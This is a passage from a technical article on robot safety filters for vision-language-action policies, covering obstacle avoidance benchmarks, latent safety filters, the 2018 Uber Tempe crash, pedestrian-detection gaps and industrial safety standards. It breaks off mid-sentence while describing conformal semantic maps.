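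Agarwal measured the effect of an outdated position more directly, with an obstacle that moved 30 centimetres at 5 centimetres per second. The policy disturbed the obstacle in 46.0% of runs without a filter, and in 30.3% with a filter that used only the obstacle's starting position. Agarwal then followed the obstacle with optical flow, which tracks small patches of the image from frame to frame. The rate fell to between 22.8% and 24.8%, whether the software updated the position at every step or once a second. With an update every four seconds, it rose to 30.0%. One update per second is enough for an obstacle this slow, but an obstacle that crosses the arm's path in 1.5 seconds needs much faster tracking.

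Repeating detection during the run didn't reduce collisions. They stayed at 30.1%, largely because the software rejected any new position more than 5 centimetres from the last one, to avoid jumping to a different object. When the obstacle was stationary, repeated detection raised the collision rate by 8.8 percentage points because the fitted shape changed from frame to frame. This supports the choice in KNOWS to fit the shape once and then move only the centre. The drawback is that if someone knocks over a tall bottle, its ellipsoid stays upright.

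### Why the comparison with AEGIS is rough

KNOWS collided in 27% of static runs on average, and AEGIS, with full actions, in 31%. These figures don't show that KNOWS is safer, because Park and colleagues didn't run AEGIS itself. Their fixed filter imitates its design but corrects actions differently. They also counted collisions differently, failing a run for contact with any obstacle other than the target, whereas *SafeLIBERO* checks whether one designated obstacle has moved by more than a millimetre.

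The two counts give almost the same result for the unfiltered policy, about 82% and 83%, because an unfiltered arm tends to hit things hard enough that nearly any method of counting will register the collision. The counts can differ more with a filter, which leaves more borderline cases. In Agarwal's tests with six types of obstacle motion, counting only runs with recorded contact lowered the collision rate of AEGIS from 35.7% to 23.6%. That 12-point difference is three times the gap between KNOWS and AEGIS.

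### Collisions despite a true outline

The fixed filter's results on static obstacles are a useful control. The simulator supplied the obstacle's outline, so the filter couldn't choose the wrong obstacle or fail to find it, and the obstacle didn't move. The arm still collided in 21% of runs on average, with rates from 4% to 36% depending on the tasks.

Hu and colleagues mainly blame perception for the collisions. It can't explain all of them, as was also the case in Agarwal's tests with exact positions. The outline was equally accurate in every task group, so the large differences in results between groups suggest that the layout matters too. In some layouts, an obstacle may be beside the path of the unprotected forearm or of the object in the gripper.

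A true outline doesn't guarantee a correct 3D shape, so a poorly fitted ellipsoid could still have caused some of these collisions. English and colleagues also used exact positions, but in one task, which was to put the milk in the basket with an obstacle nearby, only 46% of their runs were collision-free, compared with 78% for AEGIS. They suspect their simplified shapes left too little clearance. Better perception wouldn't fix this if the filter replaces a well-measured object with a crude shape.

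The object in the gripper accounts for a large share of collisions. When Zhen and colleagues removed the held object from their whole-arm filter, the share of runs with no disturbed objects fell from 97.4% to 77.5%. KNOWS protects only the gripper, so the objects it holds probably cause many collisions.

### VLPSA: avoiding whatever takes up space

VLPSA, a filter that Wilkinson and colleagues presented in September 2026, divides the space around the arm into small cubes and uses depth readings to mark each one as occupied or free. It doesn't need a list of objects. A candle counts as an obstacle because it takes up space, even if no model recognizes it as a candle.

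The filter needs a smooth function h that is zero at the surface of every obstacle and positive in the free space between them. VLPSA gets it by solving Poisson's equation, which physicists use for things like the temperature in a heated room with cold walls:

∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f, with f < 0 in free space and h = 0 on every surface

In one dimension, with two obstacles 0.4 metres apart and f = −2, the solution is h = x(0.4 − x). It is zero at both obstacles and highest halfway between them, at 0.04. The solution works as a control barrier function even though its value isn't a distance, and a single solution covers all the obstacles, whatever their shape.

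To protect the whole arm, the software places points all over the arm's surface and applies the barrier condition to each one. It enlarges the obstacles slightly so that the surface between the points also stays clear. When the gripper picks up an object, the software adds points around it.

Small cubes make the map more accurate but slow the computation. For a workspace 2.4 metres across, one update with 1-centimetre cubes took 262 milliseconds, which is too slow for moving obstacles. Wilkinson and colleagues instead use 3-centimetre cubes for the whole workspace and 1-centimetre cubes only around the task, which reduces the update time to 8.5 milliseconds.

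They compared VLPSA with the unfiltered policy and with AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, giving AEGIS the true obstacle labels.

| | Collision-free | Task completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without a filter | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA, held object unprotected | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had about a third as many collisions as AEGIS, but it also completed fewer tasks, so the share of runs that were both safe and successful was about the same. The results varied a lot by task. In the Long group, VLPSA nearly doubled this share, from 26.0% to 50.2%. In the Goal group it fell from 76.8% to 53.2%, with no gain in safety. (These figures count only collisions in which the visible shapes overlapped or the obstacle moved without recorded contact. The original 1-millimetre rule gives much the same ranking.)

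Wilkinson and colleagues give three reasons for the remaining collisions. The cameras never see some obstacles, a held object can slip in the gripper, and the simulator sometimes registers contact with an invisible shape larger than the object, which throws the arm off course. Unseen obstacles would matter most in a real kitchen. The map treats hidden space as free until a sensor detects something there, while Bajcsy and colleagues' ground robot treats all unseen space as an obstacle. VLPSA could also erase a wine glass from the map, as ray-casting could, because it clears a cube when the sensors measure a surface well behind that cube.

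VLPSA doesn't have to name the hazard, but it does have to name the target, or the arm could never pick anything up. On the real robot, the software takes the target and destination from the task description, finds them with the detector YOLO, and stops treating the space inside their bounding boxes as an obstacle. A box around the wrong object therefore removes that object's protection. Even a correct box around a bowl may include part of a wine glass next to it, leaving that part unprotected.

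VLPSA takes the target from the task rather than from the policy, so it can still protect an object when the policy targets the wrong one. In some of the simulated runs, the filter pushed the arm off its path and the policy then tried to pick up an object it wasn't supposed to touch. VLPSA kept blocking the arm, so the task failed but the object was safe. KNOWS, which takes the target from the policy, might have accepted that object as the new target.

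The hardware test used a Franka arm that had learned from 430 obstacle-free demonstrations to put a banana in a bowl. With the filter, it completed the task in a cluttered scene without touching anything else. In another trial, it succeeded twice while a person and a ball kept entering its workspace. These were demonstration runs, and the researchers give no success rates.

### Rules that geometry can't express

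Like a SLAM map, a map of occupied space misses the rug. A robot arm that relies on one would also miss a letter on a table. The owner might say "don't put anything on the letter", but a grid of 1-centimetre cubes doesn't show the paper as separate from the wood.

A filter based only on geometry also gives every object the same margin. Suppose the arm should stay 50 centimetres from people but may pass within 1 centimetre of a mug. A 50-centimetre margin around everything would keep it from reaching a bowl 30 centimetres from the mug, while a 1-centimetre margin would let it pass right next to someone's face. Other rules depend on what the arm is holding, such as not carrying water over a laptop, or on which contacts are harmless, such as pushing past a plush toy. SafeLIBERO's collision count wouldn't capture any of these distinctions. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a newer benchmark that covers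 both physical and semantic safety, found that training on more varied data made VLA policies safer but didn't fully fix their semantic errors.

One solution is to use the geometric filter for everything and add a detector for the rules that need words. If the detector finds a person, the software widens the margin around the occupied cubes in that part of the map. If the detector misses the person, the arm comes closer than it should, but the filter still keeps the arm from touching them as long as the depth sensors detect them. The rule about the letter, however, depends entirely on the detector.

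## "Avoid the wine bottle": learning a written rule without a separate detector

An engineer could avoid needing a separate detector by training one network on both the camera images and the rule. The simplest way would be to add the rule to a VLA policy's instruction, but current policies tend to ignore such rules. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) instructed π0.5 not to hit or grasp any object. The arm still tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a white box on the way. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) reports that negation had no detectable effect on which task another policy, OpenVLA, carried out in a simulated scene.

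Tabbara and colleagues therefore trained a separate safety filter that takes the rule as text. It only estimates whether the arm's next action is safe under the rule. Unlike AEGIS, it doesn't search for the wine bottle or draw a shape around it.

### Filters that work on a latent

A latent is a list of numbers that an encoder computes from the camera images. A latent world model adds a second network that predicts how these numbers will change if the robot takes a given action, so the robot can test actions without moving.

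Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a safety filter on such a model. They labelled camera images as safe or failed and trained a classifier ℓ(z) to be positive for safe latents and negative for failures. They then trained a network to approximate the kind of value function that Santos and colleagues computed on a floor grid. Here the classifier replaces the distance to the forbidden region, and the world model's predictions replace a model of the robot's motion.

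This method can express rules that aren't about places. In one test, a robot arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations with spills. The researchers deliberately trained a policy on bad grasps, and it spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled candy in four, losing only one Skittle in three of those. A keep-out box around the bag would not have helped, because the arm was supposed to touch the bag.

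The filter can prevent only the outcomes that its world model can predict. It worked on Skittles bags in new colours but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. It also has only one built-in rule, and a new rule requires a new value function. *AnySafe* (2025) removes this limit by letting the user supply an image of the situation to avoid, while Tabbara and colleagues let the user supply words.

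### How the filter learns the rule

Their filter uses a latent but no world model, because it learned by trial and error in a simulator that supplied the consequences of each action. The encoder is the vision-language part of π0.5, unchanged. It processes two camera views, the text of the rule, and the gripper's position together, and outputs 968 lists of 2,048 numbers. The software averages these into one list, z. For the same table, z is therefore different when the rule is "avoid the wine bottle" than when it is "avoid the milk box".

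A network called the critic takes z and a proposed action. Its output, Q, estimates how small the arm's safety margin will get if the arm takes this action and then moves as safely as it can. During training, the simulator supplies the true margin:

h = distance from the arm, or anything it holds, to the nearest forbidden object − 2 cm

The critic learns to match the target

(1 − γ) h + γ min{ h, best Q at the next step }

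where γ ends up close to 1. Suppose the margin is 10 centimetres now, but the best the arm can manage from the next step on is 1 centimetre. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.09 centimetres. The critic thus learns to give the action a low value while the arm is still well away from the bottle.

At run time, the robot carries out the planned action if Q is above a small positive threshold. Otherwise, the software generates 100 random variations of the action and picks, from those that pass, the one closest to the plan. In the stacking task, it also considers 100 suggestions from the actor, a second network that learned to choose the safest action. If nothing passes, the robot carries out the actor's action. This selection takes about 220 milliseconds, but only 50 are available at 20 steps per second, so the simulator had to wait for the filter. Using the actor's action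 directly takes 43 milliseconds and was about as safe on most tasks.

### Exact positions and camera images

In two of the tasks, a milk box, a wine bottle and a black book stand on a table, and the rule names one or two of them. The arm has to move a block to a goal area or wipe up dirt without touching the named objects, but it may touch the others. In the third task, the arm stacks coloured blocks, and the rule names the next block, as in "grasp the red cube". Simple scripted controllers moved the arm and ignored the rule.

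Tabbara and colleagues trained one version of the filter on camera images and another on exact object positions from the simulator. They tested both in the same 50 scenes per task.

| | No filter | Exact positions | Camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grabbing: hit a forbidden object | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Grabbing: task completed | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wiping: hit a forbidden object | 84% | 48% | 72% |
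| Wiping: dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |
| Three blocks: correct order | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| Three blocks: stack completed | 0% | 48% | 52% |
| Four blocks: correct order | 0% | 94% | 64% |
| Four blocks: stack completed | 0% | 14% | 0% |

Working from images instead of exact positions hurt performance much more in some tasks than in others. In wiping, the camera version's collision rate was 24 percentage points higher. It got the order right 30 points less often with four blocks, but about as often with three. In grabbing, the two versions collided equally often, though the camera version completed fewer tasks. Perception may not account for the whole difference, because the version with exact positions also received the rule as a simple code instead of words and trained for ten times as many rounds.

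Even with exact positions, the filter let the robot hit a forbidden object in nearly half of the grabbing and wiping runs, so much of the problem lies in the critic or in the choice of actions. Learning several rules at once may be part of the difficulty. When the researchers trained a separate filter for each object, the collision rate with exact positions fell from 48% to 18% in wiping but stayed about the same in grabbing.

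The videos of failed runs show some of the causes. When two forbidden objects stood close together, the arm sometimes avoided one and hit the other. In the main camera view, the arm can overlap an obstacle behind it whether or not they touch, and the filter has no depth readings to distinguish the two cases. AEGIS and the other filters that build 3D shapes do use depth. Wiping often failed because the arm jittered in front of an obstacle until time ran out.

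### New objects, colours and wordings

A filter could reduce collisions by avoiding every object, whatever the rule. To test for this, Tabbara and colleagues put two objects in each scene and named only one in the rule. They steered the arm towards the forbidden object in one run and towards the permitted object in another. They repeated the test with objects the filter had not been trained on: a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box.

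| | Touched forbidden object | Touched permitted object |
|---|---|---|
| Grabbing, familiar objects | 26% | 74% |
| Grabbing, new objects | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping, familiar objects | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping, new objects | 56% | 70% |

If the filter ignored the words, the two rates in each row would be about equal. With familiar objects in the grabbing task, they differ by 48 points, which is good evidence that the rule matters. With new objects they differ by only 8 points, so the filter barely distinguished forbidden objects from permitted ones in that task, though the researchers describe the results as partial transfer. π0.5's training data probably included such objects, so the encoder may well represent a moka pot even though the critic hasn't learned to avoid it.

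The stacking results look better. With three blocks, the order was correct in 82% of runs with new colours and in 72% when the blocks were also cylinders instead of cubes. However, one of the three blocks is the base, which leaves two to choose from, and the researchers always placed the wrong one nearer to the gripper. A filter could get the order right by starting with the farther block, without using the words. The four-block version is harder to solve this way. New colours lowered its share of correct orders from 64% to 44%, and a filter that only learned to skip the nearest block would choose the correct first block about half the time.

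There is even less evidence on wording. Every collision rule had the form "avoid the" plus a name, so phrasings such as "stay away from the bottle" or "don't touch the wine" were never tested. The only test of a different wording called a cylinder a "cube" and gave 64% correct orders. Rewording often changes what a detector finds, and it could change this filter's behaviour too. There was also no real test of new combinations of names. Three objects allow only six rules with one or two names, and the filter probably trained on all of them.

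Adding a new kind of rule, such as "don't spill the milk", requires a way to mark failures during training. Distance to an object can't show whether something has spilled. Tabbara and colleagues therefore tested whether vision-language models could judge failures from images, using 500 simulated frames and rules about avoiding objects. The best model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, was right 76% of the time but recognized only 56% of the failures. A filter that learned from its labels would treat many collisions as safe.

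### Training the policy itself

Policies can learn to follow prohibitions if their training includes them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, tested π0.5 on instructions such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". When trained only on ordinary instructions, it succeeded in 2.6% of simulated runs. They added small layers to the network and trained them to treat such an instruction like one that names a permitted food. Success rose to 88.5%, with no new robot demonstrations and almost no loss on ordinary instructions. However, the method adapts the policy to a given set of prohibitions. The tests also mainly concern what the arm picks up and where it puts it, so they don't show that the arm would avoid a wine bottle on the way.

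Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, instead trained a policy with a cost for unsafe behaviour. The policy learns to maximize its expected task reward subject to

expected total cost ≤ b

Each violation adds 1 to the cost, and training adjusts the weight of the cost to keep the average cost within the limit b. The violations include colliding with things that have gone out of view, damaging fragile objects near the target and touching dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. The robot practised in many simulated homes.

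Total violations were 83.58% lower than with FLaRe, a method that trains for task success alone, and the success rate was 3.85% higher. In the hardest task, finding an object and picking it up, average violations fell from 43.4 to 8.1 per run. Most of the benefit remained when colours, lighting and materials changed. But eight violations per run is still a lot, and a limit on the average allows some runs to have many more. Hu and colleagues object that this kind of training makes safety a soft objective, with no explicit mechanism to enforce a boundary while the robot is running. A later method, *ShieldVLA* (2026), reduced violations by a further 57% on average.

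The owner can't add a rule to SafeVLA by stating it. The costs are fixed during training, so if they don't cover the wine bottle, someone has to define a new cost and train the policy again.

### What a person can check

With a detector, the owner can check the camera image before the robot moves and notice if the box is around the sauce bottle instead of the wine bottle. An engineer can also replace the detector without retraining the controller, or trace a collision to a wrong name, a wrong position or the filter itself. The latent filter outputs a single number for each action, so if that number is wrong, the engineer can't tell from it whether the filter confused two objects, misjudged a distance or ignored the rule. Reading a policy's attention, as KNOWS does, recovers some of this information, but only about the target.

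A step that people can check isn't necessarily more accurate. Li and colleagues also had a vision-language model rewrite each prohibition as a positive command for π0.5. Anyone could read the new command and spot a mistake, but the robot succeeded in only 55.7% of runs, compared with 88.5% for the trained layers. A latent can also keep information that a box discards, such as how a bag is hanging from the gripper. Because the filter doesn't have to depend on one box, a single wrong detection can't remove the bottle's protection.

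The encoder can still be a single point of failure. If it gives the same latent to a safe scene and a dangerous one, no filter using that latent can tell them apart. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. With colour images alone, the filter failed to lift the pan in time in 17 of 20 trials. With infrared images as well, it succeeded every time. A detector working from the same colour images couldn't have measured the temperature either. But an engineer who has to list the quantities a rule depends on would probably notice that temperature was missing, whereas a learned latent can omit it unnoticed.

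Engineers can test a latent statistically even if they can't read it. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, sort recorded actions into cells with similar latents and similar movements, then calculate

overlap = safe actions in cells that also contain an unsafe action / all safe actions

If 300 of 1,000 safe actions share a cell with an unsafe one, the overlap is 0.3. A filter that makes one decision per cell must reject at least 30% of the safe actions to block every unsafe one in the data. A trained filter can make finer distinctions within a cell, but if the overlap is high, it may still have to reject many safe actions. Mootz and colleagues also limit the chance of accepting a new unsafe action by calibrating the filter's threshold on recorded unsafe actions, much as Dixit and colleagues calibrated their boxes. This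 bound may not hold for objects unlike those used in calibration, such as a moka pot when the filter was calibrated on bottles and books.

None of these studies compares a latent filter with a detector-based one on the same tasks, so it isn't clear which would protect the wine bottle better. Engineers can also combine the two approaches. When Zhang and colleagues moved their policy to a real robot, they added a separate model to estimate the positions and orientations of objects, because real camera images differ from simulated ones. This gave them an intermediate result to check, but it also added a component that could misjudge where an object is.

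## Avoiding people: the 2018 Tempe crash and person detection since

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with an experimental automated driving system built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Mislabelling, which in the experiments so far might make a robot knock over a carton, contributed to her death. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the crash from the car's own data.

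The car's software classified objects using a fixed list of categories: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, and "other" for objects it couldn't identify. It had no open-vocabulary detector. The software also used an object's category to help predict where the object would go. It generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it treated an "other" object as standing still.

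### The last six seconds

The car was travelling in the right lane at about 44 miles per hour when its radar first detected the woman crossing from the left.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the lane to the left and standing still |
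| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. Calculating a velocity takes at least two positions, so after every change the woman appeared to be standing still. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved 3.6 metres, about the width of a lane, between the second and sixth rows of the table. When a label lasted long enough for the software to measure her movement, it combined that movement with the usual goal of a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the lane.

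At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right, the side she was walking towards. Within 0.3 seconds, that plan no longer worked.

The software never labelled her a pedestrian because, according to the NTSB, she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design didn't consider jaywalking. The software could sometimes predict such a crossing from a person's measured velocity, but only if it kept detecting that person and kept the label "pedestrian", so a brief correct label would not have been enough.

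The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. It then held off braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over, but it didn't alert the operator when this pause began. Uber had added the pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. By the end of the pause, the car could no longer avoid the woman, and the software was designed not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe. The car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and it hit her at 39 miles per hour.

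Besides the pause, the car's limits on its own braking were a problem. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her when the pause began. If it had started braking at once but kept to those limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 35 miles per hour, because the braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. The police estimated that the car could decelerate at an average of 9 metres per second squared on that road. Braking that hard after a delay of 0.2 seconds would have cut the impact speed to about 14 miles per hour.

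Within its own braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it could have avoided the pedestrian by braking as late as a little over two seconds before impact. By then its sensors had been detecting her for more than three seconds. A correct prediction of her path at any time in those three seconds would have let the car stop in time.

### The operator, the company and the Volvo's brakes

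The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system while distracted by a personal phone, which was streaming a television show. The operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including from about six seconds to one second before impact. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

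The NTSB also blames Uber's inadequate safety culture. The company had cut the number of operators per car from two to one in autumn 2017, and it rarely checked the video that would have shown an operator using a phone. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off when driving the car because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. These results are somewhat optimistic because the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Still, Volvo's emergency braking or an alert operator would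 probably have saved her even though Uber's system mislabeled her.

### What a free-text detector would have changed

Uber's software kept only one label at a time. With an open-vocabulary detector such as OWL-ViT, "person" and "bicycle" could both score high without either replacing the other. A rule such as "keep away from people" would also apply whether or not there was a crosswalk.

Many fixed-list classifiers make their categories compete through a formula called softmax, which turns the raw scores s into shares that add up to 1:

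p_i = e^(s_i) / (sum of e^(s_j) over all categories)

Suppose the only two categories have raw scores of −3 and −6, both poor matches. Softmax gives the first a probability of 95%. A detector that scores each query separately would give it about 5%, so software could reject it. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) warns that softmax classifiers can be highly confident about mobility aids unlike any in their training data. The NTSB doesn't describe the formula in Uber's software, so softmax may not be why its labels kept changing.

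Free text would not have made the woman easier to see. Open-vocabulary detectors work on camera images, and she became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, long after radar and lidar had detected her. The car was then about 38 metres away. To avoid hitting her, it would have had to brake harder than Uber allowed. An open-vocabulary detector might also have missed her, as similar detectors missed objects in the street scenes of Mütze and colleagues.

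A "person" score that kept rising above and falling below the threshold would have caused the same problem as the changing labels if the software still discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions. The pause before braking and the operator's distraction would also have remained.

Uber's fixes didn't require free text. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and braked without the pause. When Uber simulated the crash, the revised software labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking more than 4 seconds before impact, and avoided her. Uber ran this test itself, but the result suggests that the way the software used its labels mattered more than the number of labels.

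### People whom detectors miss

Camera-based detectors still miss some people much more often than others. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight fixed-category detectors on images of about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. At a score threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of pedestrians on average, with a range from 5.6% to 41.9%. The table shows how the average miss rate changed with what the camera could see.

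| Pedestrian | Change in miss rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A hip, knee or ankle hidden | +21.1 |
| A shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | +12.2 |
| An eye, ear or the nose hidden | +4.7 |
| Legs straight and together | +6.8 |
| Seen from the side instead of from behind | +6.3 |
| At least one elbow bent | −4.9 |

A parked car typically hides a person's legs, so the biggest effect occurs where people step out into traffic. People crossing in front of a car also tend to be side-on to it, as the woman in Tempe was, though her bicycle was on her far side and didn't hide her legs. The detectors missed people with bent elbows less often. Bent elbows often mean that someone is carrying or pushing something, so carrying things doesn't seem to make people harder to detect in general, though a large object could still hide their legs.

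The best evidence on an open-vocabulary model concerns posture. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) rendered 200 construction scenes with the same workers either standing or kneeling, squatting and bending in poses taken from real footage. OWLv2, given the queries "person" and "worker", had a detection rate 14.7 percentage points lower for the posed workers than for the standing ones. A crouching person takes up less of the image, but a gap of 10 points remained after the researchers matched the heights. In a smaller set of 130 uncrowded people, the gap could have been due to chance.

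Training data is a likely cause. According to *HitoMi-Cam* (2025), about 85% of the people in COCO are upright. *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion* (2026) tested search-and-rescue detectors trained with and without examples of people lying down. Without those examples, average precision on people lying down fell almost to zero with every architecture tested.

Collecting more footage may not help if software then discards the unusual examples. Agarwal and colleagues examined a labelling pipeline that removes people from the data when it can't locate their joints with enough confidence. People in low postures passed this filter 0.26 to 0.66 times as often as others, depending on how the posture was identified. The researchers recommend keeping a valid box around a person even when the pose estimate is poor.

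With the right training data, a detector can find people in abnormal postures almost as reliably as people in normal ones. *Real-Time Video Anomaly Detection Using YOLO Pose Estimation and CLIP-Based Semantic Scoring* (2026) reports that a detector fine-tuned on indoor scenes found 96% of people in abnormal postures, such as lying or sitting on the floor, and 98% of those in normal ones. The test covered only 360 people, in scenes much like those used for training. An off-the-shelf detector prompted with "person" doesn't have the benefit of this fine-tuning. The prompt "person lying on the floor" might work better, but only if the model was trained on enough pictures of people lying down.

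In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) trained seven fixed-category detectors on video of nine kinds of pedestrian, including people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes. The best detector had a mean average precision of 49.5%. Cane users were the hardest category, and the detectors often confused them with other pedestrians. This would matter for a rule like "give people with canes more room", though not for one about keeping away from people in general. Among the wheelchair categories, people pushing an empty chair had the lowest scores. The people in the videos were graduate students acting in a car park, so the results may not carry over to people who depend on these aids. In the wheelchair benchmark mentioned earlier, every model recognized powered chairs less reliably than manual ones, though the test had only 47 images of powered chairs.

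In a 2019 study by Brandao, cited by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. Those detectors are now out of date, and comparable figures for open-vocabulary models are hard to find. Testing detection of children is especially important for household robots, which may encounter a crawling toddler, who is both small and in an unusual posture.

### Posters, mannequins and reflections

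Detectors can also report a person where there is none. *VISLIX* (2025), a tool for examining a vision model's errors, attributed some of these false alarms to objects or backgrounds with a colour, shape or pattern like a person's. Its explanations are plausible, but they are machine-written guesses. Measured error rates for posters, mannequins and reflections seem scarce.

A poster of a woman shows a woman, so a detector that matches words to images is likely to label it as one. Stored maps of rooms have the same problem with pictures printed on objects. Depth readings can help with a poster because it is flat, but a mannequin is shaped like a person, and a person standing still may be hard to tell from one. A depth camera may place a person's reflection behind the mirror, where the robot can't reach. But software that deletes every person who seems to be behind a wall could also delete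 someone standing behind a glass door.

When a robot must keep away from people, falsely detecting a person usually only reduces the floor space it can use. A false detection becomes dangerous when a rule allows an action only if a person is present, as in "run the saw only while someone is watching".

False alarms also do harm when engineers overreact to them, as Uber did with its one-second pause. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the pause, but it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, down from 45.

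### How industrial robots protect people

Factories mostly avoid these problems by using sensors that react to any body, human or not. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), usually called ISO 10218-2, is the current international standard for installing industrial robots. It includes most of an earlier specification for robots that share their space with people. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy, lists three ways of sharing: a person guides the robot by hand, the robot limits the force of any contact, or the robot monitors speed and separation. In the third, the robot slows down as someone approaches and stops if they come too close.

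A related standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), or ISO 13855, covers how far a sensor's detection zone must extend from the danger. In outline, the distance is

S = K × T + allowances

where K is the speed at which a person approaches and T is the time the whole system takes to respond, including stopping the machine. The allowances cover things like an arm reaching past the edge of the zone. If a person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the machine stops within half a second and the allowances are 0.9 metres, then S is 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7 metres. If the robot can move towards the person, the distance must also cover the robot's own travel before it stops.

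A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever reflects its beam, so it stops the robot for a kneeling worker, a wheelchair or a woman with a bicycle without having to tell them apart. It also stops the robot for a trolley or a mannequin. But a scanner that measures a single horizontal slice of the room won't detect a person lying below that slice.

The industrial rules also handle uncertainty differently from Uber's car. ISO 13855 has a separate clause on the distance required when the direction of a person's approach is unknown. The cautious approach is to assume that the person is walking straight towards the machine, whereas Uber's software assumed that an unknown object was standing still. A car could hardly use the cautious assumption at full speed. Uber's car, with its braking limits, needed about 3.5 seconds to stop from 44 miles per hour. A person can walk 5.7 metres in that time,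 so the car would have to brake for almost anyone on the pavement. The assumption is more practical in a factory, which can keep the public out and where a robot arm can stop much faster than a car.

Neither ISO 13855 nor ISO 10218-2 names a learned person detector as an accepted safeguard. ISO 13855 covers devices such as light curtains, scanners, pressure-sensitive mats and two kinds of camera system. One kind checks whether something has blocked a known pattern, and the other measures distance by stereo vision, so neither needs to recognize a person. ISO 10218-2 makes other standards binding, including ones on the reliability of control systems and on equipment that detects people, but none on machine learning. Developers therefore have no agreed way to show that a learned detector is good enough, although the standards don't explicitly ban one.

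Reliability ratings illustrate the difficulty. *More safety for humans and machines*, by the safety-scanner maker SICK, explains that the older standard often required "performance level d" for everything, while the new one sets a level for each safety function according to its risk. Level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Engineers can meet such a target partly by having a device test itself for broken components, but these tests don't catch a detector missing a kneeling worker when all its components are working.

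These standards don't cover most of the robots people would instruct in everyday language. ISO 10218-2 applies to workplaces that admit only working adults, and it excludes service robots, consumer products and places open to the public. ISO 13855 applies to people aged 14 and over and doesn't cover running, jumping or falling. ANSI, the US standards body, notes that developers of other robots can still use the safety principles in ISO 10218. A home robot could therefore use a scanner to stop for anything in its way. But a child running down a hallway may move faster than the walking speed assumed for adults in a factory, so the developer would have to work out a new safety distance.

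## Semantic maps that keep several possible labels

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can provide part of the evidence developers need to show how reliable a learned detector is. It replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers, large enough to include the right one at a rate the engineer chooses. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a robot's map. The map keeps every plausible label for each patch of ground, and the robot obeys the strictest rule attached to any of those labels.

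### From past errors to a threshold

The map is a grid in which each cell holds a probability for every label on a list, such as floor 0.7, spill 0.2 and rug 0.1. The probabilities add up to 1, but they may not match real frequencies. For example, of the cells given a 0.7 probability of being floor, 90% or 50% might actually be floor.

Conformal prediction measures how wrong the numbers get. The engineer collects calibration environments with known labels, drives the robot through each one, and records its worst error:

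score = max over paths, times and cells of (1 − probability the map gave the true label)

If the worst case in one building was a spill to which the map gave a probability of 0.15, that building scores 0.85. The engineer sorts the scores of all D buildings from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (D + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted failure rate. If this score is ŝ, the map of a new building keeps, for each cell, every label with

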